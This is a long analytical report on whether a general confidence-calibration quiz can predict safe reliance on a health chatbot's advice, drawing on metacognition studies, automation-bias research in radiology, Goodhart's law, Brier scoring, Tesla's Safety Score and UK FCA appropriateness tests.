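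In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) measured the correlations across four very different tasks. They had 181 young adults in Grenoble remember pairs of words, answer general-knowledge questions, judge which of two circles contained more dots, and pick out the letters in a short string while adding up its numbers. Each task had 40 two-choice questions, and people rated their confidence after each answer.

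The researchers measured discrimination while accounting for how good people are at the task. They began with *d′*, the measure that separates an airport officer's skill from caution. Here it describes how well people told the right option from the wrong one. They then used the confidence ratings to calculate meta-*d′*, the *d′* that would produce those ratings if a person made perfect use of the evidence behind each answer when rating their confidence.

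metacognitive efficiency = meta-*d′* ÷ *d′*

Someone with a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1.4 has an efficiency of 0.7, because their confidence ratings didn't reflect all the information behind their answers. The table shows how strongly people's results correlated between each pair of tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | Efficiency, group model | Efficiency, individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
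| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and letter strings | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| General knowledge and dots | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| General knowledge and letter strings | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Dots and letter strings | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The group model gives the strongest correlations. It estimates how closely people's true efficiencies are related after allowing for the noise in a 40-question score, which suits the psychological question of whether the mind has one general capacity for judging itself. The estimates are imprecise (the 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94), and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data.

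The operator knows only users' scores, not their true efficiency, so the last column is the relevant one. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the operator selects the quarter of users with the worst discrimination on general items. If scores follow bell curves, about a third of these users would also be in the worst quarter on the other subject, compared with a quarter of users picked at random.

Average confidence carried over somewhat better than the individual efficiency scores did, but calibration also depends on accuracy, which varies with what people know. For example, a nurse and a pub-quiz champion might both be 80% sure of their answers on average, whatever the subject. Suppose the champion gets 80% of general questions and 50% of drug questions right, and the nurse does the reverse. On the general exercise, the champion would be perfectly calibrated and the nurse 30 points overconfident,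 but on drug questions the reverse would be true. An operator who relied on the general exercise would wrongly give the champion the fuller answers about drugs, even though both people's average confidence was the same in both subjects.

*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025) reports similar results from a newer, preregistered study of visual perception, memory and two areas of knowledge, nutrition and global economics. Up to 15–20% of the variation between people was common to different kinds of task, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. To the researchers' surprise, the weakest relationship was between nutrition and economics, although they had matched the two tests for difficulty and appearance. The operator's exercise would require this kind of transfer, from one area of knowledge to another.

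*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* combines 10 tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. It concludes that people have only a weak general metacognitive ability, and separate, more specific abilities for perceptual and cognitive tasks. An exercise based on photographs of faces would therefore be a poor way to predict how people judge written medical advice.

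Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, offer an explanation for why results vary so much. People base their confidence on cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and a cue that is reliable in one task may mislead them in another. A drug's name, for example, may come to mind because it is the right drug or because the user has seen it advertised. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which discrimination on two visual tasks was uncorrelated because one involved the angle of the image and the other its contrast. They also cite a meta-analysis by Rouault and others, in which the average correlation between perception and memory was only 0.09 across ten experiments, versus 0.55 across nine experiments that compared perceptual tasks with each other.

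People can also learn their limits one subject at a time. In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, participants thought less of their abilities after taking a battery of tests. Their confidence during the tests had been similar across subjects, but they revised their opinion of themselves according to how they had done in each one. A nurse who has spent years learning which of her dose judgements were right may therefore know her limits there very well, and a general exercise would not measure this.

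Whether people look overconfident or underconfident can depend on the material. Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) write in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments* that people are generally overconfident on cognitive questions and underconfident on visual ones. This isn't a firm rule, since the participants who guessed ages from faces were overconfident. Still, it would be unwise to apply a figure such as "10 points overconfident" from one subject area to another.

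### From easy cases to hard ones

A professional who is well calibrated on ordinary cases may still be badly wrong about unusual ones. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, cite a study by Meyer and others that shows how far confidence can diverge from accuracy. In that study, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They received the information in stages, starting with the patient's history, and gave their diagnoses and their confidence at each stage.

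The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The scale isn't strictly a percentage, but 6.4 is far too high for people who are right about one time in 17. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, so those who most needed to check their diagnoses may well have been the least likely to do so.

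The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 40 points from the easier cases to the harder ones. Differences between people in the face-age experiment were much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The two studies used different scales and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a doctor's overconfidence may depend more on the case than on the doctor. If so, an operator who knows that a user is well calibrated on average still knows little about how that user will do on a misleading case.

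Dentists show the same pattern. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants got 70% of their answers right on the easiest mouth lesion and 35% on the hardest, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.3. Each person's confidence was also stable across lesions. Confidence on any one lesion correlated at about 0.7 or more with confidence on the rest. This stability was part of the problem, because participants' general level of confidence carried over to the lesion that most of them got wrong.

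Staal and colleagues studied 125 senior medical students in the Netherlands who were about to start hospital placements. The students diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible diagnoses. Some received no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also got an explanation. All of them then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback. They were right on 65% of the easy ones, with a confidence of 6.3 out of 10, and on 40% of the difficult ones, with a confidence of 5.4.

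The researchers summarised calibration with *R*², the share of the variation in students' average accuracy explained by their average confidence. It was 0.18 on easy X-rays and 0.02 on difficult ones. *R*² is an odd measure of calibration, because a group in which everyone was exactly 30 points overconfident would get a perfect 1. The figure for difficult X-rays also comes from only two images, so each student could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

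On average, students who had no feedback were 57% confident and 49% right. Those told whether their answers were right were 64% confident and 65% right, and those who also read explanations were 64% confident and 68% right. Confidence rose with feedback, so the gap between confidence and accuracy closed because the students became much better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether feedback also made students better at judging themselves.

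*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, argues that doctors judge their own diagnoses with the same knowledge they use to make them. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can't suspect that she has missed it. If this is right, a general exercise doesn't test medical knowledge, which is the main thing calibration on medical cases depends on.

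Doctors also need to act on their doubts. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult another source in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of the cases they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them, so they had some sense of the difficulty, but it had little effect on whether they wanted help.

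### When professionals get wrong advice from an AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that AI helped some and made others worse. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and experience with AI tools, which an operator who mistrusts general quizzes might use instead, did not reliably predict who would benefit. This held for both how well the radiologists' probabilities matched the truth and how well they separated patients with a condition from those without it. Earlier research had linked experience to the effect of AI, and the researchers suggest that their larger and more varied sample may explain the different result.

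Among people who were already qualified, the obvious items on a CV were a poor way to decide who should get which kind of assistance. Expertise still matters, since a radiologist is better at reading X-rays than a member of the public.

Wrong advice misled experienced radiologists too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists with different amounts of experience an AI's suggestions for rating mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Radiologists at every level did significantly worse when the suggestion was wrong, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The researchers did not compare this with the radiologists' performance without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The difference therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions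 with the help from right ones.

In a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch said his team planned to use eye-tracking next. Another mammography study has done so, and its results give reason to worry that good calibration won't protect people. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time.

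A calibration exercise measures how well people judge an answer after they have thought about it. A radiologist who never looks directly at a tumour has no reason to feel unsure about missing it. If wrong advice misleads people partly by changing where they look, even perfect calibration on general items might do little to protect them. The same could happen with text if a user reads a chatbot's confident answer and skips the leaflet in the medicine packet.

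Professionals notice some wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, tracked clinicians' ratings of their trust in an AI over two series of 21 written cases. In one series, average trust had risen to 5.4 out of 7 by the fourth case, then dropped to 3.6 at the fifth, when the AI made its first mistake, and ended at 3.2. In the other, it dropped to about 3.5 at the fifth case but recovered to 4.3 by the end. Lower trust after a bad recommendation may be sensible, but a nurse who stays suspicious may also reject the next correct one, which trust ratings don't measure.

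To test the operator's idea directly, researchers would have to give professionals a calibration exercise on general items and later record which right and wrong AI advice they accept in their own work. None of the studies described so far did this. The closest is Martin's analysis of radiologists, but he measured their calibration on chest X-rays, the same task the AI helped with. Any inference from general items to high-stakes reliance therefore has to combine separate results, each from different people, and the relationships that have been quantified are mostly weak.

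### What general items leave out

Real work differs from a quiz in ways that could change people's behaviour even if their calibration stayed the same. For example, in many exercises, including the face-age experiment, the two possible answers are equally common, but in medicine the alarming answer is usually rare.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, illustrate this with breast screening. Suppose a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of women without cancer, and 1% of the women screened have the disease. Among 1,000 women, the test will flag 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't. A woman with a positive result then has about a 7% chance of having cancer. If half of the women had cancer, the same result would mean an 89% chance. Someone who has learned to judge evidence where both answers are equally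 common could be wildly overconfident in a screening clinic.

Their own experiment shows how much the mix of cases can affect reliance. They asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom to diagnose colds, flu or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, and each participant had help from two versions of an AI tool. They trained one version on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, then selected the test cases so that each version was right on 30 out of 60.

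| | Balanced tool | Tool trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |
| People who relied mainly on themselves | 7 of 46 | 39 of 46 |

With the balanced tool, 20 people did better than chance at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but nobody did with the other tool. Participants had read that dengue is very rare in Europe, so they had good reason to doubt a tool that kept suggesting it, even though it was sometimes right about the invented patients. A tool that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, but the same people still behaved very differently with two equally accurate tools. If reliance carries over this badly between two versions of the same task, a quiz about capital cities is unlikely to predict it well.

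Real use also lasts longer. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer and was wrong once in every five biographies. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to about 60% in the last five. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

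The researchers expected short sessions at least an hour apart to prevent this, but found no clear benefit. In one small group over-reliance fell slightly, and several participants complained about the number of sessions. Participants may have been tired, or may have come to trust the AI as they got used to it. Either would be a problem for a score taken at sign-up, when people are freshest and least familiar with the chatbot.

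A calibration exercise also treats every wrong answer alike, whereas a sensible person demands more certainty when a mistake would be worse. If accepting a wrong answer does harm *h* and rejecting a right one does harm *k*, the expected harm is lower when people accept advice only if its chance of being right is more than

*h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

How confident a user should be before accepting a chatbot's answer about a dose depends on the harm each possible error would do. If accepting a wrong dose and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a wrong dose is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. In that case, two perfectly calibrated users might both be 85% sure of the answer, but one takes the tablets and the other rings a pharmacist. They would get the same score on any calibration exercise, although the second is safer because 85% is below the threshold.

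Most quizzes also involve no urgency, and urgency may change how people behave, as it did in the alien puzzles. A user in a hurry may know that she is unsure and still accept the first answer she gets.

Unlike quiz questions, real decisions often have no answer key. Staal and colleagues note that doctors rarely find out about their wrong diagnoses and that people tend to take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right. Users of a health chatbot have the same problem. Someone who takes a useless cold remedy on a chatbot's advice will get better anyway and may credit the chatbot. An exercise with feedback might improve a user's calibration on its own questions, but everyday use could then make the user overconfident.

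Finally, some wrong advice looks wrong only to a specialist. People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. If a chatbot gave the weekly dose as a daily one, most people would see nothing wrong. A well-calibrated user might correctly feel unsure and check, which would be enough to catch the error. But if the chatbot is right about medicines 95% of the time, a well-calibrated user who doesn't know the drug would be 95% sure of this answer too, because she couldn't tell that it was one of the wrong 5%.

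### Could a general exercise still catch the extremes?

Even if general exercises are useless for ranking ordinary users, they might still identify the few whose confidence is far out of line with their accuracy. West and Stanovich provide some indirect evidence for this. They found that people who remained overconfident in the game despite feedback tended to be more overconfident on the knowledge test.

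High confidence can also indicate similar accuracy in people with very different training. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, four groups with widely differing experience judged images of facial lesions that might be melanoma. When participants were highly confident, each group was right, on average, between 76% and 80% of the time.

An operator could flag only the users who are at least two standard deviations more confident than average on the general exercise, about 2% of users. Suppose confidence on the exercise correlates at 0.35 with confidence about medicines, which is towards the upper end of the correlations Mazancieux and colleagues found between tasks, and that both are normally distributed. By a rough calculation, about 57% of those flagged would be among the most confident quarter of users on medicines, compared with 25% of users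 in general. The flag would be informative, but it would miss about 95% of the people in that quarter.

High confidence also differs from over-reliance. The flagged users would include pharmacists whose confidence is justified as well as people who are overconfident, and in the face-age experiment overconfident people did worse mainly because they rejected good advice. The operator worries most about users who accept whatever the chatbot tells them, and they could be anywhere on the scale, including among people who judge their own knowledge modestly and accurately.

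The exercise would work best on people who can't or won't use probabilities at all. If a user claims to be 100% sure of all 20 answers and gets 11 right, luck can hardly explain the gap. The operator might reasonably avoid giving that user answers that depend on understanding a phrase like "a 10% risk". But the operator could learn this from a handful of questions, which could just as well be about medicines.

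## How could the measurement be gamed?

The health chatbot's users would have a reason to seem more competent than they are, because passing gets them fuller answers and fewer warnings. Most participants in the online experiments had little to gain from doing so. A score that predicted safe use in a pilot study might stop predicting it once users wanted to pass.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated his remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

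The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument in the 1970s and added a second harm. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. As Goodhart would expect, users who memorise quiz answers make the quiz less accurate. Campbell's second harm occurs if they do this instead of learning to check the chatbot's advice, because the quiz has then also made them less safe.

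### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism needs no cheating. A score never matches the skill perfectly, so an operator who picks the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the health quiz has an average of 12 out of 20, a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.5. A user's expected long-run score is then

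average + reliability × (score − average)

Someone who scores 18 is two standard deviations above average. Their expected long-run score is 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15, which is one standard deviation above average and equal to the pass mark.

If scores and abilities follow bell curves, about 20% of users would pass by scoring 15 or more, but only about 8% would average 15 or more over many quizzes. Roughly seven in ten of those who passed would have a long-run average below the pass mark, even if none of them cheated.

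*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest mechanism to counter, because the operator can adjust for luck, as the formula does. But the adjustment doesn't show which users were lucky. The operator would have to raise the pass mark to 18 for a user who just reaches it to have an even chance of truly averaging 15 or more. Only about 3% of users would then pass, and more than half of the users who truly average 15 or more would fail.

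Raising the pass mark also makes the extremal mechanism worse. Among ordinary scores, a higher score usually means more knowledge, but the very highest scores may have a different cause. Suppose 2% of users copy the answers and score 19 or 20, though they know no more than the average user. They make up about 9% of those who pass when the pass mark is 15, and about 57% when it is 19. The average long-run ability of those who pass falls slightly, from 13.9 to 13.6 out of 20, even though the quiz is much harder to pass honestly.

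El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure further doesn't advance the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the measure can be counterproductive. In the quiz, the large discrepancies come from people who cheat, since their scores far exceed their competence, and a few of them are enough to make the highest scores unreliable.

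The causal mechanism applies when a score and a skill are correlated but neither causes the other. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) says that in this case, changing one may not change the other. Nurses know medical vocabulary and may also notice wrong doses, because they learned both in training. A member of the public who took a weekend vocabulary course would score higher on the quiz without learning what a wrong dose looks like.

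Calibration training can have the same problem. If users are 10 points overconfident on average, a course could tell everyone to subtract 10 from their first confidence estimate. The average gap would close, but users would be no better at telling the answers they know from the ones they don't, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their order unchanged. Ma and colleagues tested a more serious attempt, a feedback session, which also improved calibration without reducing over-reliance.

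The adversarial mechanism is deliberate gaming, where someone tries to get the score without the skill. Users are the most obvious people to do this, but a company that earns money from every pass also has a motive.

### Why calibration is a poor target

Suppose a calibration exercise consists of 20 statements, half of them true, and asks how likely each one is to be true. A user who knows nothing else about the subject can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time, because half of the statements are true. The formula from the face-age experiment would give this user a calibration score of zero, the best possible. Participants in that experiment had no reason to try this, because their bonus depended on reporting what they believed.

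Another user gets 18 of the 20 right but always says she is 80% sure. Her accuracy and confidence differ by 10 points, so she looks worse than the user who knows nothing. She could close the gap by answering two more questions wrong on purpose.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, avoids both results. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right and subtract it from 1 if the answer was right or from 0 if it was wrong. Then square the difference and average the squares. Lower scores are better. The user who is right 90% of the time and says 80% scores

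0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10

| User | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Knows the subject but is underconfident | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| The same user, after two deliberate mistakes | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| The same user, with accurate confidence | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

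The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a person's true chance of being right is *p* and they state *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes they are right with probability *p* but reports *q* expects to score *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term depends on how much they know, and the second is a penalty for misstating their confidence, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who is 75% sure expects to score about 0.19 by saying so, but 0.25 by claiming to be certain.

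A pass mark can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose the operator requires a Brier score of 0.13 or lower on 20 questions. A user who is right 75% of the time and honestly says "75%" passes with at most two mistakes, which has a 9% chance of happening. If the same user says "85%" every time, three mistakes are allowed, and the chance of passing rises to 23%. Exaggerating makes this user's average score worse but a pass more likely. Honesty would again be the best strategy if the reward grew in proportion to the improvement in the score, as a cash bonus could, but the operator has only two versions of the health chatbot to offer.

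The Brier score also mixes calibration with knowledge, and knowledge accounts for most of the differences in the table. A pass mark would therefore mostly test knowledge. No scoring rule can show who answered the questions, or whether that person would notice a mistake in the chatbot's advice.

### What a determined user could do

Retakes help even users well below the pass mark. An average user, who would score 12 out of 20 in the long run, has about a 13% chance of reaching the pass mark of 15 on any one attempt, but about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The licence for doctors under discussion in Australia would allow unlimited retakes.

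Even a few leaked questions can make the test much easier to pass. If a user who would otherwise get 70% of the 20 questions right has looked up the answers to five that leaked, their chance of passing rises from 42% to 72%.

A user could have an AI take the quiz. A chatbot good enough to advise on medicines can probably answer 20 questions about them. If its answers are nearly always right, the user can also score well on a calibration exercise by copying them and claiming to be certain of each one. Some software, such as ExPerT, judges expertise from the wording of individual questions, and a user can borrow a specialist's jargon to seem more expert.

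Seeded errors are harder to prepare for, but a user who suspects a test may check the answers unusually carefully without meaning to deceive anybody. Suppose 30% of users are always careful and catch 90% of wrong answers. The other 70% catch 30% in normal use and 80% when they suspect a test. The operator seeds three errors and passes everyone who catches all three. If users suspect nothing, about 92% of those who pass are always careful. If they suspect a test, that share falls to about 38%, because more than half of the less careful users also pass.

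### Tesla's Safety Score

In 2021, Tesla began using a competence score, called the Safety Score, to choose which paying customers would get its Full Self-Driving Beta, according to Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes*. The Beta was driver-assistance software that steered on city streets and needed a careful driver to supervise it. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* reports that customers who asked for the software sent Tesla their past 30 days of driving data, and that Tesla then scored their driving for at least another seven days.

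*Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* lists five things the car recorded: forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and how often the self-driving features switched off because the driver wasn't paying attention. Vice notes that Tesla was unusually open about how it calculated the score. Drivers could therefore see what to improve, but also exactly what counted toward the score.

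Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes an old formula that defined hard braking as slowing by more than 6.7 mph in one second. The formula measured the time spent braking this hard as a percentage of all the time spent slowing by more than 2.2 mph per second. A driver who braked hard for 2 out of 100 seconds of such braking would get 2%. Adding another 100 seconds of needless moderate braking would halve the figure to 1% without reducing the time spent braking hard. This example is hypothetical, and perhaps nobody tried it. The formula also ignored hard braking while the driver-assistance features were on.

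Hard braking is a reasonable warning sign on average, since attentive drivers see trouble coming and need to brake hard less often. But when a child runs into the road, braking hard is the right thing to do, and a driver who is thinking about the score might hesitate. In autoevolution's *Tesla Safety Score Beta Shows Its Impact and Raises Doubts*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said the five factors were useful for setting insurance premiums but less so for judging whether a particular person drives safely. Missy Cummings, another specialist, agreed that the score might lead to more dangerous driving. Teslarati reported that some owners also complained of losing points for driving they considered cautious.

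Tesla began the wider release of its FSD Beta software with 1,000 drivers who had a perfect Safety Score of 100, according to TinkerTry's *Enduring the Tesla Safety Score experience* (2021), a personal blog. Drivers with a perfect score might have driven very well, hardly driven that week, or badly wanted the software. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021), an opinion piece, describes owners trying to game the system to reach 100. Tesla had apparently lowered the requirement to 91 by June 2022, according to Loveday's *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (2022).

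Most of the score measured how people drive, but users of the beta had to supervise software that was driving. Only the forced switch-offs directly measured attention to the software. The health quiz has the same weakness, since it tests medical knowledge to predict how people handle a chatbot's mistakes. These reports, several of them by enthusiasts, don't compare drivers' scores with how well they later supervised the beta, so we can't tell from them whether the score worked.

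### Tests for high-risk investments

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has much better records of how people game competence tests, and in those records the firms giving the tests are often to blame. Before selling certain high-risk investments to ordinary customers, a firm must use an appropriateness test to assess whether the customer has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. The FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022) tightened these tests from February 2023, partly to reduce "gaming".

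- The firm must ask different questions at each attempt.
- After a second failure, and each one after that, the customer must wait at least 24 hours before trying again.
- The firm may explain what the customer has misunderstood, but should not simply point out which questions they got wrong.
- The firm may mention that a retake is possible, but should not encourage one.

The feedback on the FCA's proposals included a case from a report by the consultancy London Economics, in which a company selling mini-bonds tested a customer and found the investment inappropriate for her. The company then rang her and told her to fill in the form again so that the system would accept her. She invested, the company went into administration, and she lost £80,000.

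Firms disliked some of the proposals. The FCA originally wanted the 24-hour wait to apply after the first failure too. Some respondents said many investors fail the first time because they skim the questions in irritation or are overconfident, not because they don't know the answers. The FCA accepted that a customer might narrowly fail, and allowed one immediate retake. Others said people learn best when told exactly what they got wrong. A couple thought customers could still game the test easily under the new rules.

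Customers for these investments also have to declare their investor category, such as "high net worth" or "sophisticated". In the FCA's behavioural research on the old declarations, almost half of participants put themselves in one of those two categories, significantly more than said they met the criteria. When the form also asked them to state their evidence, such as their income, such declarations fell by 36%. Firms had to check that the stated evidence met the criteria, but did not necessarily have to ask for documents. The health chatbot could ask users who say they are nurses where they work, which might deter some false claims. The FCA still considers self-certification fundamentally the wrong approach.

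Two years later, the FCA examined a sample of firms selling cryptoassets, which had only recently come under these rules. Its review, *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), found several tests that a customer could pass without knowing much.

Some multiple-choice questions had clearly implausible wrong answers. In one test, the right answer was always much longer than the others. In others, "all of the above" was right whenever it appeared. Some firms gave points to customers who claimed to know a lot. Others reused questions in a retake, usually after changing the answer options or their order. Some drew questions at random from a bank, so a customer might get several on one topic and none on a serious risk. A firm that profits when customers pass has little reason to look for these faults, though many of them could come from carelessness.

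Some firms also used a message in the declaration to encourage customers to change any figure that didn't fit their chosen category. The system kept no record of the original figure, so nobody could tell afterwards how many people had changed their answers.

The FCA's *Complex exchange traded products* (2026) covers a separate group of products that fall outside the stricter rules on retakes. Many of them multiply the daily rise or fall of a market. About 70% of customers passed the firms' tests first time, and the rate reached 100% at some firms. Half of the firms used simple yes-or-no questions that in effect asked customers to declare that they understood the risks. First-time pass rates were typically higher at these firms.

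The FCA also found that, in 82% of 531,007 trades at 11 firms, customers held these products for longer than the one day manufacturers recommend. Over longer periods, the returns can differ sharply from what buyers expect. Most firms let people trade only if they had passed a test, so many of these customers had presumably passed one. This doesn't prove that they misunderstood the product, since, as the FCA acknowledges, some may have held it longer on purpose. The FCA also didn't report whether customers with better test scores were more likely to sell on time, so its findings don't show whether the tests predict how customers use the product.

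According to the FCA's *Expanding consumer access to investments* (October 2026), the regulator will review how the test works in practice and whether there are better alternatives. It plans to consult interested parties in 2027.

### What the countermeasures cost

Changing the questions makes leaks and memorised answers less useful, but requires a very large supply of questions. Suppose each user of the health chatbot gets 20 random questions from a bank of 200. If 22 users shared everything they saw, about 90% of the bank would be public. A bank of 1,000 questions would reach the same point after about 114 users. A language model could write new questions cheaply, but somebody would have to check the answers and keep the difficulty constant. Some firms asked the FCA how many ways there are to ask whether a compensation scheme covers an investment. The FCA suggested varying the answer options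 or the number of correct options.

The operator would also have to control which topics each user is tested on. The FCA praises tests that draw one question at random from every topic, and tests with "key" questions that a customer must answer correctly to pass. Both ideas would suit a health quiz. A user who answers 19 of 20 questions correctly but thinks that doubling a dose of paracetamol is harmless shouldn't pass. However, a single key question is unreliable, because a competent user who slips would fail and an ignorant one may guess the answer.

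Even if the questions change each time, someone could still pass by luck on their tenth attempt. A waiting period slows this down, and a limit on attempts stops it, unless people can open another account. The operator could instead average a user's attempts, which would cancel out much of the luck. But if someone failed badly in March, studied, and passed in April, the March result would still lower their average.

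Unannounced checks would show how people normally behave, but, like reliance drills on the public, they risk someone acting on a planted error. The operator could ask users at sign-up to agree to occasional checks and correct each planted error straight away. Some users would then become permanently suspicious, which would help them catch real mistakes but might also lead them to reject good advice.

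Lowering the stakes removes much of the motive to cheat, but also some of the motive to try. The FCA's respondents complained that customers skimmed the test even when they needed to pass it. People would probably take even less care over a quiz that hardly mattered, so low scores would partly reflect boredom. Low stakes also make pilot studies misleading. If volunteers take the health quiz with nothing to gain, their scores may predict safe use quite well, but Goodhart expected this kind of regularity to collapse. To find out whether the scores remain predictive, the operator would have to test the quiz on people who want the fuller answers and know how to get them.

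The safest option is to use the score only for feedback. The chatbot could show users how often they were overconfident, or which planted errors they missed, and then treat everyone the same. Nobody would have a reason to cheat, and leaked questions and retakes would do little harm. But the operator would give up the user-profiling scheme and rely on users to change their own behaviour. Those who most need the feedback may ignore it, as most employees ignored the training pages they were shown after simulated phishing emails. The operator might also later use the stored scores to decide who gets which answers, and once users found out, they would again have a reason to cheat.

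### When gaming is learning

Someone who studies to pass a test may still learn what it is meant to measure. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Has Gamified Safety But Is Its Model Sustainable* (2021) describes a friend of the writer who got a speeding ticket on his first drive in the writer's Tesla. When Tesla announced the Safety Score, he studied the system, scored 100 and was, in the writer's view, "fully reformed". This is one enthusiast's anecdote, and the friend had good reason to drive well while Tesla was scoring him. But if he kept driving that way afterwards, the score made the roads slightly safer even though he was trying to get a high score.

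The FCA encourages customers to apply what they learned from one attempt to the next. It objects when they rely on their memory of the previous questions, because this makes the next attempt easier without necessarily improving their knowledge of the risks. For example, a health chatbot user who fails a question on drug interactions learns something by reading up on them, but not by remembering that the answer was B.

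New questions that test the same skill in a different form can separate these two users. The operator could also repeat the test some months later, when users no longer expect it or gain anything from it. If the improvement lasts, the quiz has taught users the skill, but if everyone now passes, it can no longer distinguish between them. A pass rate of 100% could mean that a firm's customers have all learned the material or that its questions are too easy.

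Seeded errors make it harder to distinguish gaming from legitimate checking. If a user checks every answer in the test with a pharmacist or a second chatbot, the score doesn't measure the user's own judgement. But the operator wants to predict safe reliance in real use, and a person who always checks doses with a pharmacist is a safe user, however little medicine they know. Banning outside help would make the test less realistic, but allowing it would let people pass by checking more carefully than they would when they have a headache at home.

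## When would a score justify treating users differently?

Even if nobody games the test, it will put some people in the wrong group. Suppose the health chatbot has 1,000 users, and 100 of them are unsafe, meaning they would accept enough wrong advice to come to harm. Suppose also that the test classifies 80% of each group correctly.

| | Unsafe users | Safe users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
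| Passed | 20 | 720 | 740 |

The test is clearly informative, since about 31% of flagged users are unsafe, compared with 10% of all users and 2.7% of those who passed. But a flagged user is still more likely to be safe than unsafe, because safe users outnumber unsafe ones nine to one overall.

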